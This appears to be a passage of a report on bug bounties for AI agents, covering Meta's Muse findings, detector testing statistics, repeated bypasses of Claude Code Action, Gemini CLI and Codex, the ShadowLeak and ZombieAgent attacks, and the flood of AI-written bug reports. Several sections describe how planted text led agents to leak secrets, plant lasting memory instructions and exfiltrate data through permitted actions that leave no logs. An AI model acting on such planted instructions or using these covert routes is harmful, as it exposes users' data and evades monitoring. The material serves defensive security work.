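On 2 November 2026 Meta published results from the programme. It had received more than 630 submissions, accepted 64 as valid and paid about $1.2 million, according to eWEEK. Meta described five of the findings and said it had fixed all of them.

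| Weakness | What an attacker could do | Award |
|---|---|---|
| A login check trusted requests that only seemed to come from inside | Read conversations and access tokens on test machines | $300,000 |
| A web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool | Make the agent do things its safeguards should have blocked | $90,000 |
| Specially formatted text got past a filter on emails | See one-time passcodes | $90,000 |
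| A malicious Android app could open an attacker's page inside Muse's app | Possibly obtain the app's credentials | $50,000 |
| Muse's Mac app had a weakness in its automatic updates | Run code with the app's privileges, given access to the computer | $1,000 |

About 10% of the submissions were valid, compared with about 6% across all of Meta's products in 2025. The average award was also higher:

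$1,200,000 ÷ 64 = $18,750

In 2025 the average across Meta's products was about $5,000. The largest Muse award raises the average considerably, and without it the figure falls to about $14,300:

($1,200,000 − $300,000) ÷ 63 = about $14,300

The five findings Meta described earned a total of $531,000, or 44% of all the money paid. The other 59 averaged about $11,300. Meta chose which findings to describe, so the five are weak evidence of what a typical tester earned.

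Muse's bounty paid an average of about $1,900 per submission, including those that earned nothing, compared with about $300 for Meta's products in 2025. Invited testers may account for some of the difference. The total includes the private phase, since the $300,000 award came from the months before launch. eWEEK doesn't give separate figures for the two phases, so we can't tell whether the share of valid reports fell once anyone could take part.

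Meta paid the largest award for an ordinary software fault. Muse's login check accepted any request carrying a label that a component inside the system was supposed to add. After Meta migrated the system and added a second such component, requests from outside could carry the label too. A tester who examined the check before the migration would have found nothing wrong, so a company has to repeat such tests whenever it rearranges its servers.

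The flaw Hodkasia found in Meta AI was also an access-control failure that exposed other people's conversations, and Meta paid $10,000 for it. The bounty for the Muse flaw was 30 times as large, perhaps because that flaw also exposed access tokens, which an attacker can use to enter other systems.

The researcher found the flaw about four months before launch, when the machines belonged to Meta's employees and engineers. Meta shut down the affected service and stopped automatically trusting internal requests. If the flaw had survived until September, it might have exposed customers' email. Meta has not disclosed how many test machines were exposed, what the tokens gave access to, or whether it cancelled them. Cancelling them matters because repairing a login check does not disable a token that someone has already copied.

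### From one report to a detector

The $90,000 web page worked because the model receives all its text as one stream, so a page that imitated the browsing tool's messages could pass them off as real ones. Blocking only that page would not have stopped other imitations. According to Meta, its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations of it.

To build a detector from a single report, engineers first look for a feature that harmless pages don't share. Here it was probably text on a web page made to look like a message from the agent's own software. They then write variations that keep this feature but change the wording, the layout or the action requested. They train the detector on some of the variations, mixed with ordinary pages, and test it on the rest. Finally, they decide how the system should respond to an alarm, such as by discarding the page, asking the user or only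 recording the event.

The test has to include ordinary pages, because a detector that flagged every page would catch all 100 variations. eWEEK points out that Meta published no false-alarm rate and no independent check. Even a low rate would matter at Muse's size. If ten million people each had Muse open ten pages a day, a detector that wrongly flagged one page in a thousand would raise 100,000 false alarms a day.

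A perfect score on 100 variations still leaves room for misses. Suppose the 100 were a fair random sample of all the variations an attacker might write. If the detector missed 3% of such attacks, its chance of catching all 100 would be:

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ = about 4.8%

By the usual 5% standard, a perfect score would therefore show only that the true miss rate was below about 3%. A detector that missed 1% of attacks would still catch all 100 more than a third of the time. To show that the miss rate was below 0.1%, Meta would need about 3,000 variations without a miss.

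Meta's 100 examples are not a random sample, however, because nobody has a list of every page an attacker might write. All 100 are variations on one attack, so they probably resemble one another. If they fell into ten groups, and the detector either caught or missed each group as a whole, the test would amount to ten independent tries. A perfect score would then show only that the miss rate is below about 26%. If Meta also trained the detector on the same 100, the score would show little more than that the detector had learned its examples.

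Attackers also differ from a tester who samples at random, because they discard the versions that fail and keep trying, perhaps on their own Muse accounts. If a detector's miss rate were 3%, the limit for Meta's test, someone who tried 100 independent variations would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

A page that evades the detector must still get the model to follow its instructions, and any stolen data must still leave through Sentinel. The detector is useful even if it misses some pages, because it makes attacks take more time and resources. New attacks written after Meta has finished training the detector would be better evidence of how well it works, and the public bounty pays people to write them.

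### A flaw that needed a click

Later in September, The Information reported on another flaw that a researcher had submitted through Meta's bounty. It could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine and the emails and files stored there. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, which The Straits Times describes as the third-highest of five levels, then lowered it to SEV-3. A Meta spokesperson said staff had initially miscategorized it, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*.

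To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to get a user to ask Muse to read or summarize a link to a malicious page. The user then had to choose "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Meta responded by making such warnings clearer and more prominent.

The lower rating is defensible, since an attack that needs the victim's consent will fail more often than one that doesn't. But the user had just asked Muse to read the page, so refusing meant giving up on the task. A clearer warning should lead more people to refuse, but they would still have to decide without being able to inspect the page.

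Meta uses the SEV scale for internal incidents and has a separate price list for bounties, so the downgrade did not necessarily change the researcher's award. A lower severity rating could still go with a lower award, because Meta's payout guidelines allow deductions for mitigating factors, and needing the victim to click may count as one. Press accounts do not report the amount of the award.

### The rush before launch

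While outsiders were testing Muse, Meta's own engineers found several serious flaws. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes internal documents and an interview with an anonymous Meta source. Some of the flaws were in the Linux software that runs many virtual machines on one server and keeps them apart. According to the source, at least one could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of their own virtual machine and read sensitive Meta databases. The bounty offers $300,000 for this kind of flaw.

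An internal post by three Meta executives, dated 18 September, confirms much of this. It mentions "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" (KVM is the Linux software in question) and a push to strengthen the service that began on 27 August. The work lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", and Muse launched less than two weeks after the push began, so some of it apparently continued after the launch. Engineers reduced how much of the system agents could reach and limited the network addresses that Muse's servers could contact.

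The source also said that teams had to fix flaws without delaying the launch, which led to "half-baked protections", and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. These claims rest on one person's account, and the executives' post does not support them. Koebler notes that a late security push is not unusual before a major launch. Meta told Koebler it was proud of its work to make Muse safe.

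It is unclear what role the bounty played. Koebler credits Meta's engineers with finding the flaws, though the "reported" escapes in the post could include some from outsiders. At least one escape was related to a KVM flaw that became public in July. Anyone who studies Linux can find such a flaw without using Muse, and may report it to Linux's maintainers instead of Meta. A company that builds on shared software therefore has to follow other people's disclosures as well as its own bounty reports.

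### One web page and three weaknesses

On 20 November the security firm NebuSec published an attack that began with a single malicious web page and ended with full control of a user's virtual machine. KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) identifies three weaknesses behind it. Muse uses a built-in browser for side tasks such as turning web pages into PDFs, and a flaw in that browser let the malicious page run code inside the agent's container. Sentinel misclassified some outgoing requests, so the researchers could send out the user's conversations and stored memories without triggering an approval prompt. A flaw in the Linux kernel then let them escape the container.

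At that point the researchers could reach the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). They could also alter Muse's conversations and memories. An attacker who did that could change Muse's record of what its user had said, and might influence the agent long after the page was closed.

The researchers worked in a laboratory and did not attack real users. They did not get beyond the one virtual machine into the server underneath or other users' machines. Meta's engineers had worked to strengthen that boundary around the launch. The result is mildly encouraging, though it does not show that nobody could cross the boundary.

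Meta's new detector would probably not have helped. The page attacked the browser software, not the model, so it did not need text posing as a tool's message. Testing an agent only with planted instructions would have missed this vulnerability.

NebuSec says each of Muse's protections worked as designed, which is hard to reconcile with a gate that misjudged outgoing requests. KIberblick gives a more useful explanation, that the researchers defeated each layer separately and no layer made up for the failure of the one before it. The two areas of the machine shared a kernel, so one kernel flaw gave access to both. Sentinel ran on the same machine as the agent it watched, and the researchers could send traffic around it once they had full control.

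KIberblick suggests putting such a gate outside the user's machine, where an intruder would need another working attack to reach it, and giving each credential a short life and few permissions, so that a stolen one is less useful. Neither change requires a model better at recognizing tricks.

NebuSec used an automated system to develop its kernel exploits, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*. If such systems become common, the kernel will be a weaker barrier than it was when each exploit took a specialist weeks of work.

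NebuSec says that it reported everything to Meta and that Meta fixed it all before publication. Meta has not publicly confirmed the repairs. Press accounts do not mention a bounty payment, and it is unclear whether the 64 valid findings Meta had announced 18 days earlier included any of NebuSec's. Since the attack reached one user's data but not Meta's own systems, it would presumably have fallen below the $300,000 tier.

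### Leaks that were hard to classify

In October the security firm Claroc found another leak that did not require breaking into anything. When a Muse user shared a conversation, Meta created a page that anyone with the link could open, with the conversation's title in its web address. Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links with a single search of public records of internet addresses, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links*. The researchers opened a few hundred and found a loan application, a company's internal revenue review and part of a bank account number.

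Meta paused the sharing feature while it reviewed the report. The page opened for anyone who had the link, as Meta had described. The mistake was assuming that only the people a user sent the link to would have it. A tester working from a list of forbidden outcomes might not have thought to report this, because no check had failed.

Some suspected leaks reported by Meta's own staff are even harder to confirm or rule out. One employee was discussing fishing weather with Muse when it displayed balances for accounts at two banks, Business Today reports, citing a Reuters investigation. He said he had never told Muse about his finances. Meta suggested that the model had invented the figures, and called this and other reported cases isolated incidents.

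Only Meta can find out whether the details belonged to a real stranger, just as only OpenAI can for the medical data that Uzonyi reported. A balance given to the cent is weak evidence either way, because a model can invent an exact figure as easily as a round one. Meta could search its records for an account with those balances. It could also put fake balances in test accounts as canaries and watch for them in other users' conversations.

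## When the same leak comes back: repeated bypasses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Meta trained a detector on variations of one attack on Muse because blocking a single web page would have left the other variations working. Anthropic and OpenAI have each repaired a leak, and the same researchers then showed that private data could still get out by another route.

### Three rounds at Anthropic

Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, automatically on GitHub, for example when someone files a bug report. The agent works on a temporary machine that holds secrets, such as the project's GitHub token and its key for using Claude. Nobody approves each step, and strangers may have written some of the text the agent reads.

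Elad Meged is a founding engineer at Novee Security, which builds AI agents for security testing. He attacked this software in Anthropic's own code repository, using the settings Anthropic ships, so the company could not blame a customer's careless setup. *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on his August 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes three rounds of attacks over about three months. In each round, a planted instruction led the agent to leak secrets.

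Anthropic had written 23 checks that looked for suspicious characters in a command's text, to stop the agent from running dangerous commands. Meged found that one routine, pre-approved command could start another program when given a harmless-looking option, which would let an attacker run any code on the machine and take every secret there. Anthropic then removed most of the commands the agent could run.

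Claude Code still approved more than 40 commands automatically because they only read files. It confined some of them to the project's folder but missed several, so the agent could read files anywhere on the machine. When Meged reported this, Anthropic replied that the problem fell outside its threat model (the set of attacks it aims to stop), but that it would be interested in a report showing data theft. Meged then showed that secrets the agent read would appear in a public summary of its run. Anthropic closed off the summary, but the agent could still read the files.

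In the third round, Meged needed only a new way to get the data out. Claude Code could fetch pages from about 98 websites without asking permission, mainly to read documentation. One of these sites lets anyone publish AI models and shows download counts publicly. Meged got the agent to visit pages there in a pattern that changed the counts, revealing the secret to anyone who knew how to read them.

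In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged said that Anthropic had paid bounties across the rounds, but did not give amounts. Each fix closed the hole he had reported, so he did not think the fixes were lazy. But each one also showed him where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and so where to look next.

Anthropic fixed the download-count leak in version 2.1.163, according to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The entry appeared on 23 June and rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.0 out of 10. It does not name a finder, but Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, links it to Novee's reports. Anthropic had patched all three flaws by 6 August, according to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code,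 Gemini CLI, And Codex*.

### How safe steps add up to a leak

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that turns the model's output into commands and decides which ones to allow. Meged argues that the vulnerabilities were in how the harness decided what to trust, and that planted text was only how attackers reached them.

In the second round, for example, it was reasonable to let the agent read a stranger's bug report, to let it read files without asking, and to publish a summary of its work. Together, these decisions let a stranger read the machine's secrets. It is fair to call a command "read-only" when its output appears on a developer's own screen, but misleading when the output goes to a public page.

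Meged proposes checking again when the software uses a command's result, as well as when it first approves the command. Before publishing a summary or fetching a page, the harness could check whether the agent had read a stranger's text or a secret during that run. That check would cover leak routes nobody has reported yet, whereas closing off the summary covered only one.

Another approach is to keep secrets where the agent cannot reach them. Google had tried this by removing them from the process in which its agent ran commands, but Meged found that the agent could still read them from a second process on the same machine.

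### Google and OpenAI repair the same kind of weakness

Meged found the flaw at Google in Gemini CLI, a coding agent that Google used to sort bug reports. Google's administrators could limit the agent to a list of commands, but in fully automatic mode the software ignored the details of that list. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) reproduces Google's 24 April advisory, which gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Both reported it through Google's bounty program.

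Google changed two general rules, so its software now enforces the command list in automatic mode and no longer assumes a project's folder is safe to load settings from. The second change broke some customers' automated workflows until the customers adjusted them, and Google warned that the first could make others fail without an error message. Customers who had locked their software to an older version also had to upgrade it themselves.

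Meged praised Google for calling its repair an "Update to the Trust Model", because the name refers to the design. But the advisory does not mention the secrets left in the second process. Limiting the agent to a few harmless commands should make those secrets harder to reach, though anyone who got past the command list might still find them.

The scores of 10.0 and 6.0 are a poor measure of how seriously the two companies took the problem, because they come from different versions of the scoring system and rate different kinds of flaw. Google's flaw let an attacker run any command, while Anthropic's only let an attacker get data out.

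OpenAI's flaw was in a workflow that used its Codex agent to find duplicate bug reports. An early stage read text written by strangers and had almost no permissions. A later stage worked in the same folder and held a GitHub token. OpenAI checked the early stage's answer, but an attacker could also make that stage write a file that the later stage would load as instructions. OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs with separate copies of the project. Underhill reports that OpenAI also documented the file as untrusted input, but that other organizations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

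### Other researchers found related flaws at Anthropic

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes another series of reports on Claude Code Action. On 12 January, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, told Anthropic that outsiders could get past the check on who may start the agent. Anthropic fixed this in four days. RyotaK then reported unsafe settings in an example that Anthropic had published and many projects had copied. Several rounds of fixes and new bypasses followed between February and April. On 17 February, attackers exploited a similar mistake in the GitHub setup of Cline, another coding agent.

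Anthropic paid RyotaK $3,800 for these flaws and a $1,000 bonus for the bypasses. By June RyotaK had reported around 50 separate flaws that let an attacker get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

Others reported flaws in the same product. In February the security firm Tenable (2026) found one that exposed all of a workflow's secrets. A HackerOne bot dismissed the report as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened it the same day, rated it low severity, and later raised the rating to medium. In June Microsoft (2026) described a flaw in the tool the agent uses to read files.

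Anthropic's fixes for the flaws RyotaK reported included ignoring comments and bug reports edited after a run was triggered. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes an attack on this kind of cut-off. A person with no right to start the agent could wait for someone else to start it, then move the cut-off forward so that the agent accepted later text.

While these researchers' reports were still confidential, only Anthropic could see all of them, so it was in the best position to notice that they had a common cause.

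### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI faced a similar problem with ChatGPT. The security firm Radware reported a leak it called ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Hidden text in an email made Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information from many sources, collect data from the user's inbox. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer could not see the leak on its own network. Radware (2025) announced the flaw on 18 September.

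Attacks like this made ChatGPT add stolen data to a link that the attacker controlled. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from changing links. On 26 September, eight days after the announcement, Radware's Zvika Babo reported the email attack that the firm later named ZombieAgent. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that an attacker could supply several ready-made links and learn the data from which ones ChatGPT opened.

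The download-count leak at Anthropic worked on the same principle. If an outsider can observe which of several permitted actions an agent takes, the agent's choice can carry information. Checking each action separately will not reveal the leak, because each one is allowed.

A rule about ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations, had a similar gap. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connected account, but Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and the account afterward. A single malicious file could therefore plant lasting instructions that made ChatGPT leak the user's later conversations.

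Babo sent an improved version that Radware says worked every time, and Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 77 days later and more than four months after it fixed ShadowLeak. Radware (2026) made the attack public on 8 January. Radware's timeline lists no payment, and OpenAI's safety bounty did not yet exist.

OpenAI's new fix limited which links from emails ChatGPT may open, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. This addresses the cause more directly, because it checks where a link came from as well as whether ChatGPT altered it. It would probably have stopped ShadowLeak too. But it works only if the rule for which links are safe is sound, and Anthropic's approved list included the website that Meged used.

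### Does paying for each bypass hide the design flaw?

Meged accepts that Anthropic was right to pay him and says it treated him well. But he argues that a bounty sets a price on one bug, so a company can pay generously many times and still treat each report as an isolated problem. Closing a report implies that the problem is over, even if the design that caused it has not changed.

The second round at Anthropic supports his view. Anthropic closed off the public summary but did not treat the file reading as a vulnerability, so Meged could use it as half of his next attack. Anthropic's position makes some sense on a developer's own computer, where the developer can read the files anyway, but much less on an automated machine that processes text from strangers.

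Meged's company sells security testing, so it benefits if people believe that ordinary patches are not enough. But RyotaK's roughly 50 reports come from a different firm and suggest the same pattern.

The main argument for paying each time is that a researcher who stops getting paid may stop reporting. Someone who has already bypassed two fixes knows the software unusually well and can probably test the next fix faster than a newcomer. If Anthropic had rejected Meged's third report as a repeat of the second, it might have learned about the download counts only after a criminal exploited them.

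Patches also reduce the damage until a redesign is ready. Meged's first attack let him run any program on Anthropic's machine, while his last only let him read data, although an attacker could use a stolen key to regain some of that ability. A redesign takes longer and, as with Google's, may require customers to change their own systems.

It is less clear how much harder each repair makes an attack. Radware's new route was slower than the old one, but the news report *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* says the firm found it "with modest effort". Meged says his attacks became harder to detect with each round, and that the last one did not connect to an attacker's server and left no logs. Patches that block the routes that are easier to detect can leave a company with attacks that its monitoring is less likely to catch.

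### Paying for a lasting repair

A company could pay the finder to retest each repair before it closes the report. The finder needs to spend some hours trying to get around the repair, because repeating only the original attack would have missed the weakness in OpenAI's restriction on altering links. The company has to pay for those hours even if the repair holds.

Anthropic's $1,000 bonus to RyotaK came close to this, but it rewarded successful bypasses, so a researcher who spent a week confirming that a repair worked would have earned nothing. People who find leaks sometimes retest the repairs anyway. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Noma Labs, another security firm, found a leak in the desktop version of Claude Code and then got around Anthropic's first repair. Anthropic then released a more complete one.

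A bonus for identifying the root cause would address a different problem, which is that paying per bypass rewards a tester for holding back. Suppose that each bypass pays $4,000, and a tester who has found one suspects that the same design allows three more. If each of the three has a 50% chance of still being available when the tester gets to it, reporting them one at a time is worth another $6,000 on average:

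3 × 0.5 × $4,000 = $6,000

A bonus of slightly more than $6,000 for explaining the design flaw right away would cost the company about the same and could save it months. OpenAI's existing 15% bonus for high-quality reports would add only $600 to a $4,000 reward. Deciding whether a tester has found the real cause is difficult, so the company could pay part of the bonus immediately and the rest if its engineers base a repair on the explanation.

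Grouping reports by design flaw takes little effort. A workable test is whether one practical change would have stopped every attack in the group. Keeping secrets off the machine that handles strangers' text would have stopped all three of Meged's thefts, so they belong together. "The model obeys planted text" is too broad a group, because no single repair fixes it. Google grouped reports this way when it covered Meged's and Lisichkin's in one advisory, though it did not say there how it divided any reward.

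A company can also use grouping as an excuse to pay less, by calling the second report in a group a duplicate of the first. To avoid this, it can use groups to plan repairs and still pay for each new bypass.

The company could also offer the finder a contract after the second bypass. The finder could then see the planned repair and the surrounding code before release, and would no longer have to break the repair to get paid. Neither Meged's interview nor RyotaK's article mentions such an offer from Anthropic. OpenAI's plan to have Cathedral attack its defences alongside its own staff is similar, but it followed a break-in at a competitor.

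A company that contracts with one finder should also keep its bounty, since researchers from several firms found flaws in Claude Code Action. The contract should let the finder publish after the flaw is fixed. Meged used his talk to tell other companies how to look for the same weakness in their own agents, which they could not have learned from a confidential report to Anthropic.

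## Too many reports: curl, Apple and the cost of checking

A company that pays for each new bypass, as Anthropic did, needs enough staff to check every report it receives. By 2026 many programmes did not have enough, because AI tools let people write reports much faster than anyone could check them.

Curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, was one of the first projects to stop paying for reports of security flaws. Its code runs in phones, cars and televisions, but a small team maintains it. Before AI-written reports became common, the team confirmed more than 15% of reports as security flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. The maintainers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20.

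The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and leader, blamed worthless AI-written reports, worse work by human reporters, and people who seemed more interested in finding fault with curl than in improving it, according to LWN, a news site for open-source developers.

Bounty programs received poor reports before chatbots existed. Google estimated, before the 2026 surge, that about 90% of submissions to its bounty had little or no practical importance for security. AI made such reports much quicker to produce.

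### Why both bad and good reports increased

People once needed some understanding of a flaw to describe it convincingly, so reviewers could treat a convincing report as a sign of careful work. A chatbot can now write an equally convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and the reviewer still has to run the code to check it.

In March 2026 Bugcrowd said its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Some of the reports came from beginners who let AI agents submit findings that nobody had checked, and some from automated systems that sent near-identical reports in bulk. Bugcrowd also suspected several security companies of sending thin reports from many fake accounts so that their AI systems could learn from its reviewers' verdicts which findings were valid.

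The same tools also find real flaws. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. Most of the reports were about ordinary faults. The share with visible signs of AI use rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since many people don't mention using AI.

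Among reports that maintainers had ruled on, those involving AI were about as likely to be valid as others from the same project and quarter. Their validity rate also rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. However, maintainers left 52% of the AI reports from 2026 undecided, up from 43% in 2024, so part of the rise may come from which reports they judged.

The odds that a report was valid were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times as high when they had used it to diagnose the cause. Using AI to write the text made no measurable difference. People who reproduce bugs may be more careful, so we can't conclude from the study that AI caused the improvement. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-written test cases for reproducing bugs, compared with 5.1% of the others.

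Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, after verifying each one themselves. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two, and had not yet decided on the rest.

### curl after the bounty

In March 2026 curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), worthless reports had almost stopped after the move, and the team was again confirming 15–16% of what it received, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

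Suppose curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025, of which at most five were security flaws. Over a period of the same length in spring 2026, it would have received 200 reports and confirmed about 31 as security flaws. The team would have had about six times as many flaws to fix and almost twice as many other reports to check (169 instead of 95), although more of those now described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

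Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who wanted quick money, but better AI tools probably explain much of the change. Stenberg asked other developers what they were seeing, and people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend.

Maintainers have to check even a strong model's findings. In May 2026 someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran it on curl's code, and the output listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team accepted one, which was of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

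Later that month Stenberg wrote that curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. For each real flaw he had to verify the claim, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. He already worked 50-hour weeks, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

The team then stopped accepting security reports from 1 July to 3 August. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that he ignored the one report that reached his private email during the break. Maintainers returned to work they had neglected, and several other projects took a similar break. Paying customers kept their support, but no new company bought a support contract, which Stenberg took as a sign that curl's users were not worried. He was writing on the day reports resumed, did not yet know whether attackers had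 benefited, and expected a backlog with more duplicates than usual.

The Internet Bug Bounty, a HackerOne project that rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software, also stopped taking submissions, at the end of March. HackerOne said AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, depended on that funding and stopped paying rewards.

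### Apple's cap

In June 2026 Apple limited how many new reports each researcher could have open at once. Anyone who reached the limit had to wait 30 days before filing again, although Apple said researchers could easily request a higher limit at any time. Apple did not disclose the limit, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026).

Bynario, an Italian security company with seven employees, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks. Sims writes that the team tried to report five and that the cap initially blocked them, but 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* says Apple blocked further submissions after the team reported five. Both accounts rely on the Financial Times and say that Apple contacted Bynario about its findings after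 the newspaper took up the story.

One of the flaws Bynario found was in an old password option for Screen Sharing, a macOS feature for controlling a computer remotely. Someone logged in through that option could read protected files and then gain full control of the machine. Bynario's chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Nobody sold it. Apple fixed the flaw on 27 July, according to TechRadar.

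A cap on open reports limits a team with 50 real flaws as much as a spammer with 50 invented ones. It also means testers can report only as fast as the company checks. If the cap were five and Apple took 30 days to close each report, Bynario would need about nine months to file its fiftieth flaw. Someone else with the same AI tools could find many of those flaws in the meantime. A cap that rises with a tester's record avoids much of this problem. Bynario already had a record with Apple, which had patched one of its 2025 findings.

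### Proofs, deposits and bans

Other programmes chose different barriers. Oyama and colleagues list several, including those at Node.js and the bounty platform Immunefi. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying bounties for the time being, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

| Programme | Barrier | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | Permanent bans for mass submission | Offenders |
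| Bugcrowd | Review, and possibly a 30-day suspension, after ten invalid reports in a row | Anyone with such a run |
| Bugcrowd | Identity check before reporting to the bounties it manages | Everyone |
| Bugcrowd | Limit on open reports | Testers with poor records |
| GitHub | Working proof of actual harm | Everyone |
| GitHub | Limited submissions until the tester has a good record | Mostly newcomers |
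| Cantina | Deposit, on some bounties | Everyone |
| Immunefi | One report a day until the first paid one | Newcomers |
| Node.js | No reports from people without a record | Newcomers |
| Nextcloud | No payment, and screenshots to show that the reporter checked the flaw by hand | Everyone |

Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives $100 as an example of a deposit. Cantina, a bounty platform, refunds it for valid reports and honest mistakes, and keeps it for spam, AI-written filler and deliberately exaggerated severity. Suppose a spammer hopes for a $5,000 reward and loses the $100 whenever a report fails. Sending a report pays on average if its chance of success is above about 2%:

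$100 ÷ ($5,000 + $100) = 1.96%

The deposit therefore stops people whose reports almost never succeed, but someone whose AI tool is right one time in 20 would still gain by sending every report it produces. An honest tester loses the $100 only if a reviewer mistakes their report for spam.

GitHub (2026) split its bounty into two tiers from 27 July. The public tier pays $10,000 for a critical flaw and $250 for a minor one. The invitation-only tier pays at least $30,000 and $1,000 respectively, and responds faster. Testers qualify for the invitation-only tier with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low ones. People without a good enough record on HackerOne can send up to four reports to establish one.

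The split pays proven testers more without raising the payment for every report. But a newcomer who finds a first critical flaw earns a third of what an established tester would. When Google raised its rewards in 2024, a few very productive newcomers accounted for much of the gain that Wang and colleagues measured. People like them can choose a programme that pays newcomers more.

### GitGuardian's objection

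Requiring a working proof seems fair because, as Stenberg notes, building one used to be a hard part of a reporter's work and now takes an AI prompt or two. But for some leaks, a tester can produce the proof only by carrying out a real attack.

GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, found private keys belonging to valid web certificates. Certificates prove a site's identity to visitors, so anyone who has the key may be able to impersonate the site. GitGuardian reported the keys to their owners, in some cases through bounty platforms, whose reviewers always asked it to demonstrate an attack. Doing so would have meant decrypting real traffic or impersonating a working service, which could be a crime. Reviewers closed most of the reports as "informative", a label that brings no payment, and the companies did not revoke any of the certificates involved. GitGuardian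 eventually contacted the organizations that had issued them.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets and benefits when companies take leaks seriously, but its example is convincing. Anyone can check mathematically whether a private key belongs to a certificate without accessing the owner's servers. The reviewers could have confirmed the leak this way, so demanding an attack added nothing to the evidence.

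Some programmes exclude leaked credentials. A platform employee told GitGuardian that paying for them could create a market for stolen passwords. GitGuardian suggests making reporters disclose where they found a credential, so that the owner can trace the leak and reject stolen credentials. It also wants every company to keep a simple reporting channel, without rewards or registration, alongside its bounty.

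### When a barrier pays

Oyama and colleagues examined whether barriers help the companies they are supposed to protect. They extended Gal-Or and colleagues' model of the race between testers and attackers, using the version in which a searcher's chance of winning depends on the ratio of their effort to their rivals'. They added a cost of joining, which only testers pay, and a cost of checking reports, which the company pays. Attackers never submit reports, so barriers do not affect them.

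A tester joins if the expected gain covers the cost of joining. Testers keep joining until the next one would only break even:

chance a severe flaw exists × chance of being first × (bounty + value of reputation) − cost of searching = cost of joining

In the paper's main example, the chance that a flaw exists is 0.5, the bounty is 20.46 and the reputation is worth 10, in made-up units. Ten attackers are also searching. With 25.8 expert testers (the model allows fractions), each has a 1.69% chance of being first and spends 0.1285 on searching:

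0.5 × 0.0169 × 30.46 − 0.1285 = about 0.13

That matches the initial joining cost of 0.1285. When the platform raises the cost to 0.175, testers leave until 8.8 remain. With fewer rivals, each has a better chance of being first (2.3%) and searches about 17% harder. Their combined effort still falls by 60%, from 9.25 to 3.68, and attackers win more races.

The company's cost has three parts:

cost = chance a severe flaw exists × (attackers' combined chance of being first × cost of a break-in + testers' combined chance of being first × bounty) + checking burden × testers' combined effort

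The checking burden combines how many reports a unit of searching produces with how much work each report takes, so it isn't a price per report. A break-in costs 30 units in the example. This table splits the company's cost into its parts:

| | Low barrier | High barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Damage from break-ins | 8.65 | 12.21 |
| Bounties | 4.45 | 2.07 |
| **Total if checking is free** | 13.10 | 14.28 |
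| Checking, at a burden of 0.4 | 3.70 | 1.47 |
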